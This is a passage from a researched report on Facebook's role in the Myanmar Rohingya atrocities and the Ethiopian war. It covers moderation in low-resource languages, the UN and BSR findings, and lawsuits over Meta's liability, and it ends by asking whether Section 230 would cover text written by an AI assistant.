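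Checking information is harder with a free assistant, though. A Free Basics user with two news sites in the menu could read both newsrooms' reports for free, while a customer with only free ChatGPT reads one company's summary of them. In the Philippines, users of free Facebook got the headline without the story. An assistant's user gets the story but may have to pay to check it against the source. Asking the same assistant again isn't an independent check. The Uzbek plan that covers several rival assistants partly provides one, although the assistants can repeat the same error.

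Deployers could fix some of this by adapting Facebook's old technique. If the assistant's own servers supplied plain-text copies of the cited pages, which use very little data, the operator could treat them as part of the free service. Publishers would have to agree, and the operator would have to identify the traffic correctly, which the European tests suggest can't be assumed.

Vodafone Türkiye announced a rise in ChatGPT traffic, but that rise, like Cell C's WhatsApp figures, doesn't show whether customers used other services less. Operators could find out by comparing how often prepaid customers open health and news sites before and after an assistant becomes free, with separate results for those who buy the least data.

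## What went wrong with Facebook in Myanmar?

By the mid-2010s, Facebook was the main information gateway for most people in Myanmar who were online, but the company had hardly anyone who could read their posts. In August 2017, after years of hate speech on the platform, the army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and drove about 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Facebook has admitted it acted too slowly. Nobody has established how much of the violence it could have prevented by acting sooner.

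### From almost no internet to 20 million users

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's people used the internet, and a SIM card could cost more than $200. The government opened the mobile market to competition in 2013, and Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar began selling service in 2014. SIM card prices fell to as little as $2, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most subscribers had smartphones.

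Most of these phones came with Facebook already installed. Phone shops often set up the customer's account as well, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Many customers never learned their user name or password, and some shop owners used these details to extort money from them.

Mobile operators also exempted Facebook from data charges. Lars Erik Tellmann, who ran Telenor's business in Myanmar until July 2018, told Reuters that his company had done this "fully on our own". Free Basics reached Myanmar in 2016 and ended there in 2017.

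Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar in 2015 and about 20 million by mid-2018, in a country of about 50 million people. The number of people behind those accounts was probably lower, because many users had two to six accounts. But those who were online relied heavily on Facebook. Some government departments had a Facebook page and no website, and in March 2018 the government announced the president's resignation on Facebook.

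Free data alone can't explain Facebook's dominance. Facebook already had more than 7 million users when Free Basics arrived, and the user count rose 29% between January 2017 and January 2018, even though the programme ended during that period. The operators' own offers probably mattered more than Free Basics, but they came alongside cheap SIM cards and preinstalled apps. People also liked having messages, news and videos in one place, and felt left behind without Facebook. This fits the LIRNEasia researcher Helani Galpaya's view that price was not the main reason. A ban on zero-rating like India's would probably have slowed Facebook's growth in Myanmar without preventing it from becoming a gateway.

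### What Facebook heard, and when

Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker on a fellowship at Stanford University, visited Facebook's headquarters in November 2013, before most people in Myanmar had a SIM card. She warned Elliot Schrage, the vice-president for communications and public policy, about hate speech and false reports on the platform. Schrage put her in touch with Internet.org and two other officials. Callan told Reuters that none of them could deal with the problem.

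She returned in March 2014 with an official from a Myanmar technology organisation. She recalled in WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* that Facebook seemed to see the country as "a connectivity opportunity rather than a big pressing problem". Between March and December that year, Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, sent Facebook specific examples, including a Burmese page with a promise of genocide against Muslims in its name. Facebook removed the page.

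In July 2014, a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman in Mandalay spread on Facebook and elsewhere. One Buddhist man and one Muslim man died in the riots that followed. The government tried to contact Facebook, failed at first, and briefly blocked the site. Chris Tun, a consultant who eventually arranged meetings, said Facebook agreed to act on false stories that officials reported by email. But its staff could not read the posts, so the officials had to translate them into English.

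Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and the technology entrepreneur David Madden gave another in May. About a dozen employees attended each in person. Facebook staff had therefore heard much the same warning from a film-maker, a researcher, a local technology hub and the government more than two years before August 2017.

Facebook could have hired Burmese speakers to read posts and still kept a strict standard for deleting them. It had reasons to be careful about removing posts. The army had restricted the internet during protests in 2007, and WIRED found that some people played down the danger of hate speech because they feared the authorities would use it as an excuse for censorship.

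### August 2017

On 25 August 2017 the Rohingya armed group ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts in northern Rakhine, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army and other forces began what they called clearance operations, which spread to hundreds of villages.

In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission published its main report on human rights abuses in Myanmar. The mission described soldiers firing into houses at dawn, raping women and girls on a massive scale and burning homes with people inside. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Satellite images and witnesses' accounts showed that at least 392 villages, 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, had been partly or totally destroyed. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The mission concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate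 and prosecute senior officers for genocide.

The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, used Facebook to defend the campaign. In a post at the height of the operations, he called the "Bengali problem" an unfinished job left by earlier governments. Officials call the Rohingya "Bengali" to imply that they are foreigners.

### Too few people who could read Burmese

Anyone could post in Burmese, but Facebook had little capacity to review those posts. In 2014, a single contractor in Dublin reviewed them. Former workers told Reuters that English speakers handled content from Myanmar at a review centre in Manila. When these reviewers could not understand a reported post, they said so and left it to Facebook. The table combines figures from Reuters, BSR and Facebook, and shows the number of users per reviewer where both figures exist.

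| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | unknown |
| Early 2015 | 2 | unknown |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 | about 1.8 million |
| 2016 and 2017 | no published figure | unknown |
| August 2018 | about 60 | about 330,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 200,000 |

Figures for the number of Burmese-speaking content reviewers are missing for 2016 and 2017, the two years that matter most. Reuters reported only that Accenture, Facebook's contractor for the work, slowly hired more Burmese speakers after 2015 and moved the operation to Kuala Lumpur, where they were easier to recruit. In 2018 a Facebook official declined to say how many such reviewers there were worldwide, calling the total "impossible to know", but said there were not enough.

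Hiring more reviewers would have helped only to a limited extent without changes to how they worked. Former reviewers, who covered several Asian countries, said they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and had been trained to leave a post up if in doubt. They reviewed posts that users had reported rather than looking for hate speech themselves. Facebook replied that it set no quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

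### Rules and complaints in English

For the queue to work, users had to know the rules and be able to report a post. Until at least 2015, both the rules and the reporting system were in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. According to WIRED, Facebook promised after the Mandalay riots to speed up a Burmese translation of its community standards, and published it 14 months later, in September 2015.

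Even people who could use the reporting system found it unreliable. One activist reported a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine, posted with a caption that called the man a traitor to the nation. Users had shared the post 229 times. Facebook answered that the photograph didn't break its rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photograph rather than the caption. Facebook then removed the post.

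Unlike ordinary users, the activists in this case had a private Facebook group where they could press employees for an answer. Facebook came to rely on such groups. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that the company's systems had detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local organisations replied in an open letter: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised.

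### The font problem

Computers store text as numbers. Under Unicode, the international standard, each number stands for the same character on every device. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a Burmese font that assigns some of those numbers to different characters. A word typed on a Zawgyi phone is therefore stored as different numbers from the same word typed on a Unicode phone, and it looks garbled on the Unicode phone. A filter that searches for a slur in Unicode will miss it in Zawgyi unless the software first detects which system the writer used and converts the text.

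In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Facebook's product policy manager, Warofka (2018), wrote that the lack of a single text-encoding standard made harmful posts harder for software to detect and for users to report, and meant less support for the country's other languages, such as Shan and Karen. Burmese was also a low-resource language. One person told BSR that there was too little Burmese text for machine learning to work well.

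Facebook's automatic translation failed badly on a post that used a slur for Muslims and urged readers to kill all of them in Myanmar. Reuters found that the English version read, "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation doesn't prove that its filters missed the post. But an official acknowledged that the detection systems also had difficulty with Burmese script.

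### No staff in the country

In 2018 Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar. Nearly everyone BSR consulted wanted the company to send some, because reviewers abroad could miss new slurs, local rumours and the meaning of a post in a particular conflict. BSR agreed in part, recommending that a small part of the team be based in Myanmar as a long-term ideal.

BSR also warned that if Facebook opened a local office, the government could threaten employees or seize equipment to get posts removed or obtain users' data. Facebook banned the commander-in-chief in August 2018, and BSR was unsure whether it could have done so with employees within the army's reach. The lack of a local office is therefore the most excusable of Facebook's failures. But Facebook could have hired Burmese speakers in Dublin or Kuala Lumpur in 2014 without endangering anyone, and its net income of $15.9 billion in 2017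 suggests that money was not the obstacle.

### What changed in 2018

Zuckerberg told the US Senate in April 2018 that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. In July the company began deleting false information that could contribute to violence, instead of only making it less prominent. That August, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. Some had been online for up to six years. Facebook removed the items Reuters sent it and said they had all broken its rules.

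Facebook banned several military leaders on 27 August 2018, the day the UN mission's report appeared (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018, *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*). That month it removed 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, and banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network. Some of the pages had posed as independent news outlets while spreading the army's messages.

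Facebook also reported that the share of hate speech it acted on in Myanmar that its own systems found before any user complained rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. It acted on about 64,000 items in that third quarter, so its systems found about 40,000 of them and users reported the rest.

Nobody knows the total amount of hate speech in Myanmar, so the 63% can't be the share of it that Facebook found. The percentage would also rise if users stopped reporting hate speech. The increase is large enough that detection had very probably improved, but Facebook would have needed to check a random sample of Burmese posts to learn how much it still missed.

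### What the UN mission and BSR concluded

The United Nations mission devoted one paragraph of its main report to Facebook. It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective", although improved in the months before the report. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide country-level figures on hate speech, which were needed to assess whether its response was adequate.

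The mission's recommendations to platforms, reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, were more specific. They include hiring enough moderators who know the language and its nuances, setting up an early-warning system with local groups, and publishing the number of complaints, how long they take to process and how many posts are removed. The mission also said that companies should carry out an in-depth human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights a product may harm and how to reduce the harm, before entering any new market. Facebook commissioned its assessment of Myanmar in 2018, more than four years after Callan's first visit.

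BSR consulted about 60 people and visited Myanmar twice between May and September 2018. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept control of the text. BSR recommended a company-wide human rights policy, regular enforcement figures for Myanmar, money for the local groups that had been helping to enforce the rules, and a system for preserving deleted posts as evidence. It also urged Facebook to prepare for the 2020 elections and to carry out assessments in other high-risk countries.

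BSR assessed Facebook's responsibility using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. BSR decided that Facebook was "directly linked" to the threats to people's safety but had neither caused nor contributed to them, because they came from users who broke its rules. The principles expect a company to help remedy harm it contributed to, but don't require this when the company is only linked to the harm.

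BSR's reasoning on this point is open to question. It found that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it mistakenly removes legitimate posts, but it treated Facebook as only linked to the harm when the company mistakenly leaves up a call for violence. One can defend the difference, since Facebook itself deletes posts while a user writes the threat. But Facebook also ranked the posts in each user's feed and chose to operate with four Burmese reviewers.

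Facebook accepted the assessment's broader criticism, which Warofka summarised as "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

### Did Facebook cause the violence?

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Miles, 2018, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*). Critics of Facebook often repeat the phrase, which Darusman used to describe social media's contribution to conflict and bitterness among the public. The mission was more cautious in writing five months later, when it called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to discrimination and violence.

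The persecution of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Discriminatory laws and policies had left most of them effectively stateless, and large numbers fled in the 1970s and 1990s. In 2012, when only about 1% of Myanmar's people were online, violence in Rakhine killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000. The United Nations mission traced the violence to a campaign of hate that political parties, monks and officials had spread through publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Some anti-Rohingya material was already on Facebook, but only a small part of the population could have seen it there.

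The attack of August 2017 also depended far more on soldiers than on public opinion. The army began building up troops and equipment in northern Rakhine early that month, before the ARSA attacks. It flew in two light infantry divisions and recruited and armed local Rakhine men. Civilians took part in some villages, mostly by looting and burning, but the mission judged that the army had organised this too. So even the civilian violence isn't clear evidence of the effect of Facebook posts.

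This makes it unlikely that Facebook was the main cause of the attack. Much more plausibly, it helped the army and its allies spread hatred and justify the operations to the rest of the country. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign* summarises a press investigation that found the army had secretly run a hate campaign on Facebook for about five years. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for courts, later examined 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from July to December 2017. It concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a wider strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya.

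These findings show who used Facebook and for what purpose, but not how many people changed their minds or behaviour because of it. Hatred also spread through officers' speeches, Buddhist temples, YouTube videos and anonymous Bluetooth messages in cafés, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*. In her view, Facebook was different because it was on every phone.

The 2014 Mandalay riots are better evidence of direct causation, because a crowd gathered soon after a specific false rumour spread. McLaughlin opened the WIRED article by claiming that the riots would not have happened without Facebook. That may be right, as the rumour first appeared on a blog and spread rapidly once it reached Facebook. But Myanmar had seen deadly riots before most people were online, and rumours had long been an important source of news under military censorship. Facebook's clearest contribution was probably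 to spread the rumour faster, which left less time to correct it.

To measure the effect of hate speech in 2017, researchers would need to know who saw which posts and where. They could then check whether places with more exposure had more civilian violence than similar places with the same number of troops. Only Facebook held this data. It preserved material from the accounts it removed in 2018 and by August 2020 had begun giving data to the UN's investigators. That data can help prove who ran the campaigns, but content alone wouldn't show their effect.

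The charge of negligence doesn't depend on this measurement, because Facebook knew by 2015 that people were using its service to threaten a vulnerable minority and did not hire enough people to read the threats. Rohingya refugees have argued in court that Facebook also owes compensation, and that claim depends much more on whether Facebook caused the harm.

### Facebook's moderation in 2026

The best recent evidence is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). From August 2025 to July 2026 the group searched for posts that international human rights law would allow or require a state to restrict. It found 612, of which 232 were on Facebook, 301 on Telegram and 79 on TikTok. The Rohingya were the target of 57% of the Facebook posts.

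The researchers watched each Facebook post for a month without intervening. By then, 132 of the 232 posts (57%) had disappeared. The researchers then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts in Myanmar. Facebook removed 3, rejected the reports on 89 and never decided on the other 8. After the researchers appealed the rejections, Facebook removed another 13. That left 84 online, or 36% of the original 232.

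Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The group suspects that some cases may have closed automatically at a deadline, without anyone assessing the post. It could not confirm this, and Facebook may instead process reports in batches.

The study may overcount Facebook's removals, because the people who posted the 132 posts may have deleted some themselves. The 100 posts that survived the first month were probably the harder cases, so the 3% success rate may not apply to reports in general. The sample also wasn't random, and it left out the most dangerous posts because the researchers reported those at once. Only 1% of the Facebook posts in the sample incited imminent physical harm. Most used slurs or mockery, or accused a whole group of being criminals, and reviewers often need local knowledge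 to judge such posts.

Facebook is clearly better at moderating hate speech in Myanmar than it was in 2014, when one person in Dublin read the reports, but some of that improvement may be reversing. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations to reduce mistaken removals. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share of this content that Facebook found before users reported it fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%.

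Some of this drop reflects Facebook's choice to allow more speech, and fewer removals don't necessarily mean more harm in every country. Facebook published separate figures for Myanmar in 2018, but its enforcement reports now give only global totals, so outsiders can't tell how far removals have fallen in Myanmar or how many people still review posts in Burmese.

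## Was Ethiopia a repeat, and have victims had redress?

Civil war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, three years after Myanmar's army drove out the Rohingya. Facebook users there named and threatened people because of their ethnicity. Facebook had better detection tools by then, but had built few of them for Ethiopian languages. Victims from both countries have sued Meta, Facebook's owner. By December 2026 no court had ordered Meta to compensate any of them, or decided whether its conduct had caused violence.

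### How much Ethiopians relied on Facebook

In the war, the federal government fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the truce of November 2022 has since collapsed. Decades of repression had stifled the Ethiopian media. In December 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cited briefings in which experts said that the country's media hardly covered the areas at war and that people used Facebook for news of the conflict.

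But Facebook was not a gateway for most Ethiopians. Meta said in November 2021 that fewer than 10% of them used it, a much smaller share than in Myanmar. Rumours can spread from Facebook to people who are offline, so it probably influenced more people than used it. Still, the Ethiopian case suggests that a platform can become dangerous well before most people depend on it. The authorities also cut off Tigray's internet for much of the war, so many of the people under attack could not see or report the posts.

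Meta had a warning nearly a year before the fighting started, when David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society groups and set up rapid channels for their reports. Gathimba, citing an internal document, writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to deleting hateful posts because deletions could hurt its measures of user engagement. A company worried about censorship might also prefer mild measures, so the preference alone doesn't prove that engagement was the motive.

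### Languages and money

Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages. In October 2021 Reuters reported on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. According to the documents, Facebook had no programs in 2020 to flag likely hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two largest languages. Facebook replied that it had since introduced them. Haugen told a committee of the British Parliament that the company's safety systems supported only two of the six Ethiopian languages she counted.

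That November, Meta said it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, but it didn't say how many reviewers it had. Lawyers for the victims put the number at 25 people in Nairobi, covering three languages for a country of nearly 120 million.

Meta also said that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and that its own systems had found about 98% of them before any user reported them. Like the figure for Myanmar, this percentage doesn't show how much Facebook missed. With Tigray largely offline, the people most likely to report these posts often couldn't, which would have pushed the percentage up.

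The best-known spending figure comes from another leaked document, described by the New York Times in October 2021. Facebook had allocated to the United States 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation, although North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users. That is roughly 60 times as much per user as in the rest of the world. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. The figure also covers only misinformation, so it doesn't show what the company spent on hate speech in Amharic. The gap is large enough that unequal treatment remains plausible even allowing for the missing fact-checkers, but nobody outside Meta can say how large it was for Ethiopia.

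### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021, posts on Facebook identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. One gave his home address, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025). Commenters called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and told others to hurry.

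On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts several times. Eight days after the killing, Facebook replied that it had removed one of them. According to the lawsuit he later brought, another was still online more than a year after his father's death.

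Meta replied publicly that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, that it employs people with local knowledge, and that it was improving its ability to catch such posts in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. In that reply, Meta did not explain why it left up posts naming a man even though his son had reported them.

The link between posts and violence is closer here than it was for the Rohingya. In Myanmar, years of hateful posts preceded an attack the army had planned. In Bahir Dar, a few posts singled out one man, readers called for action against him, and a group killed him within weeks. But the killers followed him from work, so they may not have needed the address, and no court has yet examined whether they had seen the posts. Facebook's failure to act on the reports is much better documented than any contribution it made to the death.

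Civil society groups in Ethiopia could complain privately to Meta through its "trusted partner" programme, but some said the company responded complacently. One partner recalled Facebook staff answering that they were not "arbiters of truth". Though defensible for disputed claims about the course of a war, that is a poor reason to leave up a threat against a named person, because reviewers can recognise a threat without deciding whether the accusation behind it is true.

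Amnesty International's *A death sentence for my father* concludes that many of the failures in Myanmar recurred in Ethiopia. Amnesty's *Meta failure contributed to abuses against Tigray Ethiopia* (2023) says that Meta "contributed" to serious human rights abuses. That is a graver charge than BSR's finding of a "direct link" in Myanmar, because under the UN's principles, a company that contributes to harm should help remedy it.

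In Ethiopia, Facebook most clearly repeated its Myanmar failures in how it handled warnings and complaints. Outsiders had warned it in good time, but it had few people who could read the posts, and it answered a desperate report too late. Unlike in Myanmar in 2014, it had working classifiers for the largest languages by the second year of the war. These did not save Meareg, which suggests that adding a language to automatic systems is not enough if nobody deals promptly with reports from the people at risk.

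### Four other languages

Moderation also fails in peacetime, and in languages with far more speakers than Tigrinya. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its researchers surveyed users, interviewed moderators and others, and compared the four cases (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025, *Content Moderation in the Global South*). All four languages are low-resource, though Tamil has over 80 million speakers, about 1% of the world's population (Iyer, 2025, *Lost in Translation*).

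In the Maghreb, platforms took down harmless posts but left incitement up, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), written for the research programme's funder. One reason is that companies tend to treat Arabic as a single language. Moderators in Morocco had to judge posts from across the Arab world, in dialects they did not always understand, and a moderator from the Gulf might misread Moroccan slang.

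Kiswahili also varies between Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, so a reviewer from one country may miss an insult from another or see one where none was meant. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, reduces this problem by using local moderators, but a global company would find that hard to copy in every country. Iyer writes that inaccurate moderation in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili had lost platforms their users' trust and suppressed free speech.

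Wrongful removals can do serious damage in a place with few other sources. A crude filter may not distinguish an attack from a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. If the platform deletes that post, other users lose a warning, and its author may stop posting about the subject. A company that responded to what happened in Ethiopia only by making its Amharic filter stricter would risk silencing the people it wanted to protect.

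In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha asked 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages why better tools haven't solved this problem. The experts said a shortage of text was only part of the reason. Platforms hold most of the relevant posts, rarely share them with local researchers, and invest little in markets that earn them little. Standard methods also suit English better. In Tamil and Quechua, a single word can carry several endings that change its meaning, and users often mix languages in one sentence or write Tamil in Latin letters. More data would help, but software that breaks up or discards these forms would still misread them.

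Surveys and interviews are good at finding and explaining such problems. They can't show how common wrongful removals are, because people remember their own deleted posts but rarely know how many similar ones stayed up. To measure error rates, researchers would need random samples of both deleted and surviving posts, which only the platforms can supply.

The companies' public figures on language are of limited help. Facebook told Reuters in 2021 that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages, but that total can include both a language with hundreds of reviewers and one with a single contractor, as Burmese had in 2014. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report numbers for each of the EU's official languages. In its first such report, in 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 12 for Arabic and one each for Dutch and Polish. Amharic,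 Burmese and the four languages in the CDT studies are not official EU languages, so the act doesn't require companies to publish how many moderators can read them.

### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya on 14 December 2022. His fellow petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International. Facebook posts had falsely called Tekle a TPLF agent, and he says he cannot safely go home.

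The petitioners allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts during the war, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). They seek a $2.4 billion fund for victims, as allAfrica's *Kenya* reports. They also want Meta to employ enough moderators in Nairobi to give African users the same protection as Americans. That demand bears most directly on what a company owes users whose languages bring it little revenue.

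Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in the United States. The High Court rejected this on 3 April 2025, because workers in Nairobi had been reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners filed their case. Sama, the contractor that employed them, stopped the work three months after the filing.

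Basing jurisdiction on a local moderation centre could encourage companies to reduce their risk of lawsuits by hiring moderators elsewhere or using software, even though local reviewers understand the language best. A deployer that runs an AI assistant entirely from abroad might have no local operations on which a court could base jurisdiction. The petitioners had offered other grounds that would avoid this problem, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024): Tekle lives in Kenya, the Katiba Institute is Kenyan, and Facebook has many users there. A ruling based on the number of users would reach any company with a large local audience, wherever its staff work.

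The court also held that the case raised novel questions about digital rights and certified it for a bench of several judges, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). A hearing on 12 November 2026 was to deal with Meta's objections to the petitioners' new evidence. Almost four years after the petitioners filed, the court had not ruled on whether Meta violated anyone's rights. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken the company's side.

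### The Rohingya suit in the United States

A Rohingya woman who had fled Myanmar sued Meta in California in 2021 as Jane Doe 1, and a second plaintiff later joined her. They asked for at least $150 billion on behalf of Rohingya refugees in the United States. Their main claims were negligence and product liability, the law that holds makers responsible for defective goods.

They identified three defects in Facebook's design. It rewarded extreme posts with likes, shares and comments. It then showed those posts to more people. Users could post in Burmese but could report posts only through an English interface.

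A district judge threw out the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), but based its decision on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another". Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, complains that the judges raised immunity on their own initiative when they could have decided the case on the deadline alone.

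The plaintiffs had expected this obstacle and argued that Myanmar's law should decide whether Meta was immune. The court assumed that California's rules might allow this, then looked for evidence that Myanmar's law held platforms liable for what users post. The plaintiffs' expert could not find a single Myanmar case about a social media company, and the two statutes the plaintiffs cited did not address the question. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found too little evidence of that interest in its law.

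That reasoning disadvantages people in countries where the internet has only just arrived, because those countries are the least likely to have laws or precedents about platforms. A government could try to help future victims by passing such a law. But one of the three judges, Ryan Nelson, wrote separately that no foreign rule could displace Section 230 in an American court, and the full panel left that point open.

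To decide whether Meta was immune, the judges asked whether the claims treated it as a publisher and whether others had supplied the harmful content. They illustrated the plaintiffs' theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people and the user learns to post more like it. Under the court's earlier decisions, choosing which posts to show is part of publishing. Users wrote the posts, and the algorithm applied the same rule to all of them whatever their content, so the court found that Meta had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful.

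All three judges thought those earlier decisions had stretched the law too far. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, wrote that recommending a post is closer to matchmaking than to publishing, and that it conveys the company's own message. Another federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a dangerous challenge to her. Nelson thought the case against immunity was clearer for algorithms that tailor recommendations to each person, but Berzon saw no relevant difference.

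In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, who could overturn those precedents (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*). Meta opposed the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In November the court was still relying on the April decision. The Supreme Court has so far avoided the question, most recently by declining to hear a case about Facebook's algorithms and a church shooting (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*).

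### The complaint about English-only reporting

Facebook's English-only reporting tools may have given the Rohingya plaintiffs a better argument than the one they pressed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had ruled, in a case against Twitter, that Section 230 does not always bar claims about poor reporting tools, because a company can improve those tools without monitoring what users post. The Rohingya plaintiffs mentioned the English-only reporting once in their opening brief and did not defend the point in their reply, so the court held that they had forfeited it.

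In *Jane Doe (K.B.) v. Facebook, Inc*, decided on 3 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a woman who said traffickers had used Instagram to exploit her. The judges rejected her claims about recommendations, age checks and warnings, but let her pursue the claim that Meta lacked an adequate way to report trafficking. The decision does not bind other courts, and the lower court must still decide whether American law recognises such a claim. But it leaves open a similar claim for people who cannot report danger in their own language. Such a claim might have helped the Rohingya plaintiffs, although their missed deadline would probably have remained a problem.

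Claims that survive this first stage have also become more valuable to plaintiffs. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company which loses an early argument about Section 230 cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms of every size will have to fight long and costly suits before an appeals court can confirm their immunity. Cope is right about the cost, especially for small sites, but the delay also gives plaintiffs time to demand internal records. In the Rohingya case, only Facebook held the data on who had seen which posts. No American court has examined that data or decided whether the posts caused the violence, because the case never reached that stage.

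### Britain and the OECD

Lawyers for Rohingya living outside the United States wrote to Facebook's London office in December 2021 to announce a claim in the English High Court. Their allegations were much the same: Facebook's algorithms had amplified hate speech, and the company had failed to remove it or invest in moderators who knew the country. Section 230 would not bind an English court. The lawyers would still have to show that the court has jurisdiction over the American parent company, that they sued in time, and that Facebook's conduct caused their clients' injuries. No judgment seems to have followed.

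Rohingya youth groups in the refugee camps of Bangladesh first asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project as redress. Facebook refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropic activities. The groups then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that accept these guidelines run offices called national contact points, which can mediate between a company and the people it may have harmed. By September 2022 the complaint was before the American office.

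A contact point doesn't apply Section 230 or require the strict proof of causation that a court would, so it could consider the lack of Burmese reviewers directly. But it can't order a company to pay or even to take part in mediation. The complaint doesn't seem to have led to a settlement.

### Would immunity cover text that a model writes?

The American suit failed because other people had written the posts. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information "provided by another", but it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. On a plain reading, a company whose AI assistant composes a false answer has provided that answer itself.

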